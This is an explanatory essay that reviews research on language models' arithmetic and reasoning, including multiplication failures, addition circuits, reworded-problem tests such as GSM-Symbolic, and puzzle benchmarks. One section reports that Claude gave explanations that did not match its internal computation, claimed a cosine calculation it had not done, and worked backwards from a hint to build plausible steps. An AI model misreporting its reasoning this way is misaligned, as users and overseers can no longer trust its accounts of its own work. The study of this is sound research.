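Arithmetic is a good test of whether a model has learned a rule or only familiar examples. A problem written in numerals contains everything needed to solve it, whereas tokens can hide the letters of a word. There are also plenty of new problems to test, with 81 million ways to multiply one four-digit number by another. Critics made some of their clearest forecasts about arithmetic.

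### A forecast about three plus five

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and published five random continuations. Four gave wrong numbers (seven, six, ten and five), and one turned into a story. Bender and Koller argued that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM". They treated arithmetic as something outside language that a system trained only on text could not learn.

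They presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3 at the end of May:

| GPT-3's task | No examples in the prompt | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9% | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 19.8% | 29.2% |

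OpenAI also searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of its answers. Many of its mistakes came from failing to carry a 1.

GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so it fits Bender and Koller's own definition of a language model. Anyone who wants to defend the forecast has to read the word "pure" more strictly, and Bender and Koller's paper offers two ways to do that. One is to treat some prompts as a signal that goes beyond form. They allowed that this might be true of a cue such as "tl;dr", which gets a model to summarise, and it could also be true of solved sums in a prompt. But GPT-3 got three-quarters of the two-digit additions right with no solved sums in the prompt.

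The other concerns the training text. Bender and Koller accepted that a model trained on Java programs might learn some of what the programs mean from unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a certain input. They added that its developers would have to equip it to recognise such tests. Web text is full of sums with their answers, which are much the same kind of evidence, and nobody equipped GPT-3 to recognise them. If text that contains correct sums isn't pure form, hardly any large collection of text is pure form, and GPT-2 was not a pure language model either.

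So the forecast was wrong. Bender and Koller described arithmetic as an external world. A defender could reasonably take a different position, that arithmetic is only a matter of form because its rules relate marks on paper to other marks, and that learning it has no bearing on meaning.

### Why long multiplication is hard

GPT-3's scores also fell steeply as the numbers got longer, and multiplication was much harder for it than addition. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out the calculation column by column. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that *a*₀ is the units digit of the first number and *b*₀ that of the second. Column *k* of the answer then has the total

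total_k = (sum of all products *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + carry from column *k* − 1

The last digit of the total goes into the answer, and the rest is the carry for the next column. For 37 × 27, this gives:

| Column | Products | Total with carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 7 = 49 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Tens | 3 × 7 + 7 × 2 = 35 | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 2 = 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

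The answer is 999. If the units column passes on a carry of 5 instead of 4, the tens total becomes 40, the hundreds total becomes 10, and the answer becomes 1,009. An error of one in the first carry changes every digit except the last and adds a fourth digit.

Language models normally write the leftmost digit first. Whether this answer starts with a 9 or a 1 depends on the carry from the units column, which a person would have worked out and written down at the start. Without written steps, the network has to finish most of the calculation before it writes the first digit.

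Errors also accumulate over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Multiplying two *k*-digit numbers takes *k*² single-digit products, which is 16 for four digits and 100 for ten. If a model gets each product right 99% of the time and nothing corrects its errors, it will get all of them right 85% of the time for four digits and 37% for ten. At 99.99% accuracy per product, it will get all 100 right 99% of the time. A modest improvement in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer problems solvable.

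### Matching fragments of worked solutions

The most influential study of these failures is *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit multiplications right, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025).

That drop is too steep for a system that follows the school method and occasionally slips. If GPT-4 got all nine single-digit products in a three-digit multiplication right 59% of the time, the same rate of slips would give about 39% for the sixteen products in a four-digit one (0.59 to the power 16/9), not 4%. Loeber's *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* found a similar drop in a smaller test that increased how many numbers were multiplied together. GPT-4 was right 95% of the time for two numbers under 100, 30% for three and 5% for four,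 with 20 samples of each.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, which covered nearly every problem up to three digits by three and four digits by two. The model was almost perfect on held-out problems of these sizes. But on four digits by three, one step beyond the training range, it got 2% right, as Quanta Magazine reports. The pattern was the same when they trained it on written-out solutions, and when they continued training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000. Tokenization wasn't the main problem either, because a version of GPT-2 that they trained from scratch on 90 million problems, with one token per digit, still failed on new three-digit multiplications.

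Dziri and colleagues attribute the results to the models matching fragments of solutions they have already processed. To test this, they drew each worked solution as a graph, with a node for every intermediate number and an arrow from each number to those calculated from it. They then counted how often each fragment of a test solution appeared in the training data. Fragments from correctly answered problems appeared significantly more often than fragments from wrongly answered ones. The training-statistics view predicts this, but it is only a correlation, and they couldn't look inside GPT-3 to check what it did with the fragments.

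They also explained why so many wrong products look nearly right. For each digit *Y* of the answer, they calculated how much of the uncertainty about it disappears when someone knows certain digits *X* of the question:

(*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)) / *H*(*Y*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product, so the value is 1. For four-digit numbers, the first digits of the two factors remove 79% of the uncertainty about the first digit of the product, but only 9% of the uncertainty about the second. A model can therefore use shortcuts to get the first and last digits of an answer right, but not the middle digits. The models Dziri and colleagues tested got the first and last digits right much more often than the whole answer.

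The strongest support for the prediction-only view comes from GPT-3's written working. The model had been trained on worked solutions to multiplication problems of up to three digits by two. On problems of four digits by two, it got few answers right, and 82.3% of the right answers followed working with at least one mistake. The answers that followed faulty working can't have come from that working as written. Dziri and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had memorised some products during pretraining.

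Dziri and colleagues also proved that if a system makes mistakes at a constant rate and rarely recovers by luck, its chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. But the same is true of a careful person working by hand. The proof does not account for checking the work, and it does not show that the error rate per step should stay high in later models. Their further conclusion, that instructing a model to write out its steps could not solve the problem, now looks wrong.

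### How models add

Adding two-digit numbers is simple enough for researchers to follow inside a network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found parallel paths, one of which estimates the answer while another computes its last digit exactly. They had expected to find either a memorised table of sums or the method taught in schools.

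For illustration, suppose the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97. The other path adds 6 and 9 to get 15, so the answer must end in 5. The only such number in the range is 95. This method needs no carry from one column to the next, because the rough estimate already allows for it.

The exact part seems to rely on a kind of clock arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a corkscrew, and add them much as people add hours on a clock face. On a dial with ten hours, nine hours after 6 o'clock is 5 o'clock. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes an addition module that uses several such dials at once. For 36 + 59, they would work like this:

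| Dial | 36 | 59 | Sum on the dial | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | The answer ends in 5 |

These dials work for any pair of numbers, including pairs that never appeared together in the training text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has learned only which words tend to follow which.

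Other research found methods closer to rules of thumb. Bai and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules rather than one procedure. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) identified one such rule for carries. A model that writes the leftmost digit first has to predict whether the digits to the right will produce a carry, and they found that models look ahead only one digit.

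For 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3. The tens digits add up to 9, which produces no carry by itself, so a model using this rule would start its answer with a 3. But the units add up to 12 and send a 1 to the tens column, which turns the 9 into 10 and sends another 1 to the hundreds, so the answer is 402. With two numbers, the rule can go wrong only if the next column adds up to exactly 9, which happens for one in ten pairs of random digits. With three numbers, a carry can be as large as 2, so the rule can go wrong when the next column's total ends in 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues found that models do fairly well with two numbers but fail with several, as we would expect if they used this rule.

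These errors depend on the structure of the problem rather than how common it is, so they fit the training-statistics view poorly. They come from a rule that doesn't look far enough ahead, so they don't show that the model has no rule. The same type of network can learn better rules. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its parts into a larger model and trained that mostly on subtraction. The larger model reused the addition parts for both tasks.

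### An explanation that doesn't match the calculation

When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

Critics can fairly call this explanation parroting, because it is the likely answer to such a question and has little connection with what happened inside the network. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about the method, however sensible it sounds. The network did calculate the sum, though, so the same conversation contains evidence for both sides.

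A model's answer can depend on working it writes beforehand, but not on an explanation it writes afterwards. Anthropic found that Claude's answers sometimes do depend on its written working. When Claude had to use the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched an internal calculation of the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When given a hint about the final answer, it worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

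These findings come from a company studying its own model, with a method that captures only a fraction of the network's computation even for short prompts. The researchers could therefore have missed a calculation that did take place. This possibility casts more doubt on the apparent absence of a cosine calculation than on the paths for addition, which they did detect.

### Why training misses the procedure, and a change that helps

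Marcus argues in *Math is hard* that practice helps a language model with multiplication problems similar to its training examples but never teaches it the algorithm, which is built into a pocket calculator. His example is MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters that its developers trained on 50 million arithmetic records with step-by-step solutions. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT, and a version a quarter of the size got 83%. The larger model's accuracy fell as the problems grew.

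Bai and colleagues looked for the reason. They trained a tiny network with two layers on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers, written with the units digit first so that the carries would come in a convenient order. It got less than 1% of new problems right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. A network with 12 layers did no better. Both quickly learned the leftmost digit of the answer and the two rightmost, and later the third from the right, but they never learned the four in between.

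Those middle digits depend on the most products. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on four products of its own and a carry that depends on six others. A network that computes only three of the four products correctly is probably still little better than chance at predicting the digit, so training barely rewards it for those three. Bai and colleagues found that the network gets stuck in a state where small adjustments no longer help.

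They then compared it with a network of the same size trained by "implicit chain of thought". In this method, each training example at first includes a worked solution between the question and the answer. At every pass through the data, the researchers delete a few more tokens from the start of the solution, until only the question and answer are left. The network then has to carry out internally the steps it used to read. It got all 1,000 test problems right.

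This network's first layer processes pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. The network that failed had never learned to connect the middle digits of the answer with all the relevant digits in the question.

This suggested a simpler remedy. Bai and colleagues went back to training without any worked solutions, but made the network also predict the total of each column, such as the 49, 39 and 9 in the example of 37 × 27. They added its errors on these totals to the usual penalty:

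total penalty = penalty for wrong tokens + λ × average squared error of the column totals

The number λ sets how much the totals matter. With this addition, the two-layer network got 99% of the problems right.

The training examples covered about 0.1% of all four-digit multiplications, so neither successful network can have memorised the answers. A very small network of the usual kind learned a procedure that works on unfamiliar numbers, which refutes the strongest version of Marcus's claim. The result also supports the repairable-fault view, because the fault was in the training method, and a specific change fixed it after using a larger network had not.

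Marcus can reasonably reply that the researchers already knew how to multiply and told the network which intermediate results to keep track of. That is a large hint, but the network still had to work out how to calculate those results, and children don't discover long multiplication unaided either. A more serious reply is that Bai and colleagues tested only four-digit numbers, while someone who knows the rule can apply it to numbers of any length.

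Researchers have made some progress in getting models to add numbers longer than those they were trained on. Tom Goldstein and colleagues at the University of Maryland gave a model extra information about each digit's position in its number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, according to Quanta Magazine, while a model without this information reached about 3%.

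### How many digits, and with what help

Three changes have made chatbots better at arithmetic since GPT-2: larger models with more training, written reasoning, and tools such as calculators.

Immediate answers most likely improved because models got larger and trained on more text. GPT-2 couldn't add 3 and 5. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right, while GPT-4 got 95% right in Loeber's small test of numbers under 100. Each increase in size let models handle about one more digit, but accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

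We should expect this of any model that answers immediately, because a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of computation before it writes a token. Binghui Peng and colleagues proved that some problems with many dependent steps are beyond a transformer of any given size, as Quanta Magazine explains. A larger transformer can solve larger problems, but some will always be too large for it. People doing mental arithmetic are limited in the same way, and most couldn't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads.

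Writing out the steps gets round this limit by spreading the work over many tokens. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that this lets a transformer solve a wider class of problems in principle, though Ye warned that real models won't necessarily do so. In the blog post *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023), a user showed GPT-4 how to split numbers into hundreds, tens and units and add up the partial products, and GPT-4 then applied the method to 423 × 567. Dziri and colleagues also found that worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy for most problem sizes, but accuracy still fell to zero as the numbers grew.

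Reasoning training made a much larger difference. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at Waterloo and a co-author of Bai's, tested how well OpenAI's models could multiply numbers of up to 20 digits each without tools. In 2024, GPT-4o struggled when both numbers had more than four digits, while o1 got about half of the nine-digit problems right. In early 2025, o3-mini handled numbers of up to about 13 digits.

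| Model | Reasoning training | Digits in each number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | No | 2 | 29% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | No | 3 | 59% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | No | 4 | 4% |
| o1, 2024 | Yes | 9 | About half |
| o3-mini, 2025 | Yes | Up to about 13 | Mostly right |

The University of Waterloo published an expert's view that o1's trouble with large numbers showed that such models still struggle with unfamiliar tasks. But o1 may have used the right method and made occasional errors. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 single-digit products, so a system that did this and got each product right 99% of the time would solve about 44% of such problems. Unlike GPT-4's sudden collapse at four digits, o1's score fits this pattern. The score therefore isn't evidence that o1 lacked the method, though it can't prove by itself that o1 used it.

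All the models in the table are old by late-2026 standards. Today's leading models can write much longer working and are more accurate at each step, so they can very probably multiply numbers well beyond 13 digits if they write out the calculation. Their immediate answers have probably improved much less. Bai and colleagues report that even large models of the previous generation, such as a 90-billion-parameter Llama, failed at multiplying four-digit numbers, and the amount of work a model can do per token is still limited.

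A model that uses a tool has no difficulty multiplying even 40-digit numbers, but Dziri and colleagues didn't test tool use. Companies don't always disclose when a model uses a tool, and Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be using one.

Users should now rarely get wrong answers to multiplication problems, and most of these errors should come from models that answer immediately when they could have written out the steps or run code.

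## Answers that change when the problem is reworded

A sum has more or less one form in numerals but can be put into words in many ways. Researchers have reworded many familiar problems to test whether models solve them or only recognise the wording.

### How a variant test works

A school maths problem adapted from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, concerns a boy called Oliver. He picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, which makes 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A variant test might change it in any of these ways:

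| Change | Altered problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Oliver picks 31 kiwis on Friday, 47 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday | 31 + 47 + 62 = 140 |
| New phrasing | Oliver's Sunday harvest was double the 44 kiwis he gathered two days earlier, and he gathered 58 on the day in between | 190 |
| Irrelevant detail | The original problem, but five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 190 |

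The last change shouldn't affect the total, because small kiwis still count. But o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Variant tests are partly a way to detect contamination, which means that test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind, and has also memorised the answers to 20% of the questions in a published test. On that test it will score 20% plus 60% of the other 80%, or 68%. On fresh variants it will score 60%. In general, if *c* is the share of answers it has memorised and *a* is its real ability, the gap is

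*c* × (1 − *a*)

A model that had memorised the same 20% of the questions but could solve 95% without memorising them would have a gap of only one percentage point. A small gap in a strong model therefore shows only that memorising made little difference to its score. Its training data may still have contained test questions. The calculation also assumes that the variants are as hard as the originals, and most disputes about these tests are over that assumption.

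### Familiar tasks under altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues went beyond changing the numbers and altered a rule in each of 11 tasks that models did well on, leaving the general method the same. For addition, they changed the number base. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over.

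These are GPT-4's scores on two-digit addition:

| Base | Plain question | Told to think step by step | With 16 worked examples as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had ignored the instruction about the base by asking it for the next number after a given one, such as the number after 18 in base 9, which is 20. It got 90% of these right in base 9, so it usually followed the instruction but often couldn't add in that base.

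GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both are more common in text. McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern with common and rare ciphers, as the training-statistics view predicts.

Scores fell on the other tasks too. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 74% of a set of Python programs, but only 25% when list positions were counted from 1 instead of 0. It correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 88% of the time from the normal starting position. With the knights and bishops swapped, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing, although it could say where the swapped pieces stood. Accuracy on logical deduction fell less, from 99% to 83%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

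GPT-4 scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, and Wu and colleagues think both reasoning and reciting can contribute to an answer. The last column of the table supports this view, because 16 examples are far too few to memorise base-9 addition from. GPT-4 seems to have already had most of the ability but needed help applying it.

An altered rule can also make a task harder for anyone. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9. Wu and colleagues borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence (having an ability) and performance (showing it on a given occasion). They suggest that people have the competence to add in base 9 and would show it given enough time. Models in 2023 rarely got the equivalent of more time. Reasoning training later provided it, and o1-preview then did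 almost as well on some rare ciphers as on common ones, so much of the gap between familiar and altered tasks has probably closed.

### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Changing a prompt's layout, unlike changing the base, doesn't change the right answer. For example, the labels "Passage:" and "Answer:" can be written in capitals, or a bar can replace the new line between the parts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tried such formats on 53 tasks in which the model chose from a set of answers. For each task, they picked ten plausible formats at random and compared the best score with the worst.

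The median difference was 7.5 percentage points. On several tasks the difference was over 70 points, and it reached 76 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from Meta. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median difference of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The effect persisted in larger models, with more solved examples in the prompt, and after post-training on instructions.

Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would win by at least two points in a different format. Comparing two models in a single format can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which is better.

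A system that responded only to the meaning of a question would presumably not change its answer because of a colon. But the difference between the best and worst of ten formats is larger than the difference a user would typically notice between two of them. And a model that scores 80% in one layout and 10% in another must have some ability that produces the higher score. The low score shows that the model can't use this ability reliably, which is a different weakness from lacking it.

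### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) is built around one question, while many tests of this kind involve thousands. If Alice has four brothers and one sister, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is two, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has *M* sisters, her brother has *M* + 1.

They wrote four versions with different small numbers and gave each to GPT-4 60 times. In the version with four brothers and one sister, it was right nearly every time. In a version with four sisters and one brother, where the answer is five, it was almost always wrong. This happened whether the prompt asked for careful thought or only the number. With 60 attempts, chance could move a score by perhaps 13 points in either direction, which is too little to explain a swing from near 0% to near 100%.

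As controls, Nezhurina and colleagues again described Alice's brothers and sisters, but asked how many siblings she has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. They chose the numbers so that the right answers matched those of the original versions. Models answered all three questions well, including the last, which needs the same sum as the original. So the original failures came from having to take the brother's point of view and count Alice among his sisters, not from splitting the text into tokens, a lack of knowledge about families, or an inability to add one.

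The four versions differ in their numbers and in whether they list the brothers or the sisters first. With so few versions, we can't tell which feature caused GPT-4's errors, but none of the differences changes how the problem is solved.

Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus sometimes got the hard versions right, and when they did, their working was mostly sound. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that these models can reason, but that trivial changes easily disturb their reasoning. They also saw large swings in the performance of two early reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, across versions of the problem. The swings don't fit neatly with any of the three readings of the errors. A system that only parroted text wouldn't produce sound working, and nobody has identified a technical cause that could be fixed. The training-statistics view would need evidence that one set of siblings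 is more common in text than another.

### Apple's school maths test

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school maths problems that became one of the most popular tests of language models. Because it is public, its questions are probably in training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They generated 50 new problems from each template and gave all 5,000 to 25 models.

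They also made the problems longer. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, which comes to $31. The hardest version adds a lower rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, and the answer becomes $18. In a separate set, they added an irrelevant detail, like the small kiwis. These are the results for six of the models:

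| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

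When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in the problems, the models' scores stayed close to the originals. Changing the numbers had a larger effect. They inferred that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data.

Their own table shows how much this depended on the model. New names and numbers lowered Gemma 2's score by about eight points but barely changed GPT-4o's. The extra clauses halved Gemma 2's score and left o1-preview's unchanged. If the researchers had tested only the last three models, they would have found little except the effect of irrelevant details.

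### Were the drops real?

The comparison with the original problems has a statistical weakness, because there were only 100 of them. Phi-3.5-mini, another of the small models, got 88 right and averaged 82.1% on the new versions. But a score of 88 out of 100 is compatible with a true ability of about 80% to 93%, so the drop could be luck. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this argument in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on a machine learning conference's blog. When they tested each model separately, only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a decline when they looked at the models together.

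Mirzadeh and colleagues had also emphasized how widely scores varied among the 50 sets of new problems. For Gemma 2, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. Ivanova and colleagues replied that this is normal. A model that gets 80% of such problems right will usually score between 72% and 88% on a set of 100, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely produce exactly 50 heads. The scores varied a little less than this calculation predicts.

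Their other objection is that the new problems were harder. In a problem about toys, the original total was 62, but the template allowed only totals from 100 to 500. Larger numbers lead to more addition mistakes. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that, on this template, the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points. That is most of the 5.9 points it lost on the whole test, although other templates may have used more suitable ranges. For a Llama 3 model, the estimate was less than one point.

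Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that the numbers were still small enough for the models to add almost perfectly. They conceded that most of the differences they reported wouldn't be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but said that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for which template each problem came from. This makes real differences easier to detect because it separates the difficulty of a template from the difficulty of its variants. They found a significant change in 8 of the 20 models. They also confirmed that the numbers in the new problems were larger overall. After they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

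Długosz and colleagues then changed the form of the worked examples in the prompt to find out what had gone wrong in each model. Phi-2 stopped losing accuracy on the variants when it wrote Python code to do the calculations, so its problem was probably arithmetic. A small Gemma model stopped losing accuracy when it had to list the given quantities under a heading first, which suggests that it had been losing track of what each number referred to. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model often produced no answer when the format was unfamiliar. Gemma 2 and Mathstral were the only two models for which the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

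These results, with a different fault in each model, are roughly what the repairable-fault view predicts. Długosz and colleagues call their diagnoses hypotheses because they didn't examine the networks. They tested only models from the original experiment with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

### Are the irrelevant details irrelevant?

The statistical objections don't touch the results with irrelevant details. All 25 models did significantly worse, and even o1-preview lost about 19 points.

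Mirzadeh and colleagues thought that the models turned phrases into mathematical operations without understanding them. In the models' training text, remarks about smaller fruit may usually have been followed by subtraction. One could reply that a pupil might also subtract the small kiwis, assuming that a teacher wouldn't mention them for no reason.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this reply on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant details, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 of the released problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each detail was truly irrelevant, and accepted only 117. For example, it rejected the detail that a shop had sold the same item for €12 last month, but accepted the detail that four of the boys in a problem were brothers of some of the girls.

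The drop on the full set was about as large as in Apple's experiment. On the 117 problems that passed, none of the three models lost more than two points, which could easily be chance. The GPT-4o version tested was already current in 2024, so progress since then can't explain its smaller drop. If the result holds, the original drop came largely from the questions.

But the filter is a weak point, because a language model, GPT-5.5, decided whether each detail mattered, and that is the ability in question. It may have rejected the details that confuse language models and kept the ones that don't. Claude judged the same details and would have kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the two models often disagreed about which ones to keep. The drop disappeared with either filter, but nobody reported how people would have judged the rejected details.

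In some of Apple's published examples, the models also seem to make plain mistakes. In one, Liam buys school supplies at listed prices, and the model has to work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The word "now" makes the year clear, so the answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and gave $261.90.

Apple's experiment with worked examples is evidence against the explanation that models erred only because they reasonably treated every detail in a problem as relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant detail that the solution ignored. These examples showed that such details should be ignored, but Llama 3 did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. So ambiguity probably accounts for much of the effect in GPT-4o and its successors, while the small models of 2024 had real trouble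 working out which facts mattered.

### Bigger puzzles and the "illusion of thinking"

Apple researchers returned to the question in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which tested reasoning models by changing the size of puzzles rather than their wording. It used four puzzles in which a program can check every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, and Gary Marcus treated the models' results on it as a fundamental failure. In River Crossing, several people and their guardians have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's guardian unless their own is there. The other two involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

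On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were far from their output limit. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help much, which suggests that finding the method was not the main difficulty.

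The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later explained that the paper had begun as a joke and contained errors, but two of its points were serious. First, the models had to write out every move, and the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, about five times as many as Claude could write. Lawsen reported that models could instead write a short program that prints all the moves. Second, River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Apple had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

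The objection about length is right for 15 disks but not for ten, where the models' accuracy had already collapsed even though the solution takes only 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens. Occasional slips may better explain those failures. In Apple's own data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake on the ten-disk puzzle around move 100, which is what we would expect of a system that has the right rule but misapplies it on one move in a hundred.

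The River Crossing failures are harder to explain away. With three pairs, the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude tended to go wrong after about four. In keeping with the training-statistics view, the Apple researchers suggested that written solutions for more than two pairs are rare on the web, while the Tower of Hanoi is common in textbooks.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the limit on length, but the models still had trouble at about eight disks. When the researchers left out the impossible River Crossing puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. A puzzle of that size needs a boat that holds at least four, and then it is easy because the same steps repeat: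 two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back.

The original experiment therefore gives less support to the prediction-only view than the paper's title suggests. It does show that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure, even one they could write as a program.

### Should I walk or drive to the car wash?

In early 2026, a new question spread online about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. For its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the software company Opper asked each model to choose between walking and driving and give its reasoning. On the first attempt, 42 of the 53 chose walking.

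Opper then asked every model ten more times:

| Respondent | Chose to drive |
|---|---|
| The five most reliable models | 10 out of 10 |
| GPT-5 | 7 out of 10 |
| GLM-4.7, a Chinese model | 6 out of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 0 out of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 out of 10 |
| All Llama and Mistral models | 0 out of 10 |
| 10,000 people, asked once each | 71.5% |

People also got the question wrong, more often than Opper had expected but far less often than most models did. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse on it than the older GPT-5. By then, models were solving far harder problems in mathematics, but their accuracy on this question had not risen along with that ability.

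This probably happens because the question resembles a much more common one, whether to walk or drive somewhere. The answer to that question nearly always depends on the distance, and 50 metres is a short walk. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the model focuses on the stated distance and overlooks the unstated fact that the car must come along. In the paper's examples, Gemini and DeepSeek both recommend walking, although one of the two answers describes the question as trickier than it sounds.

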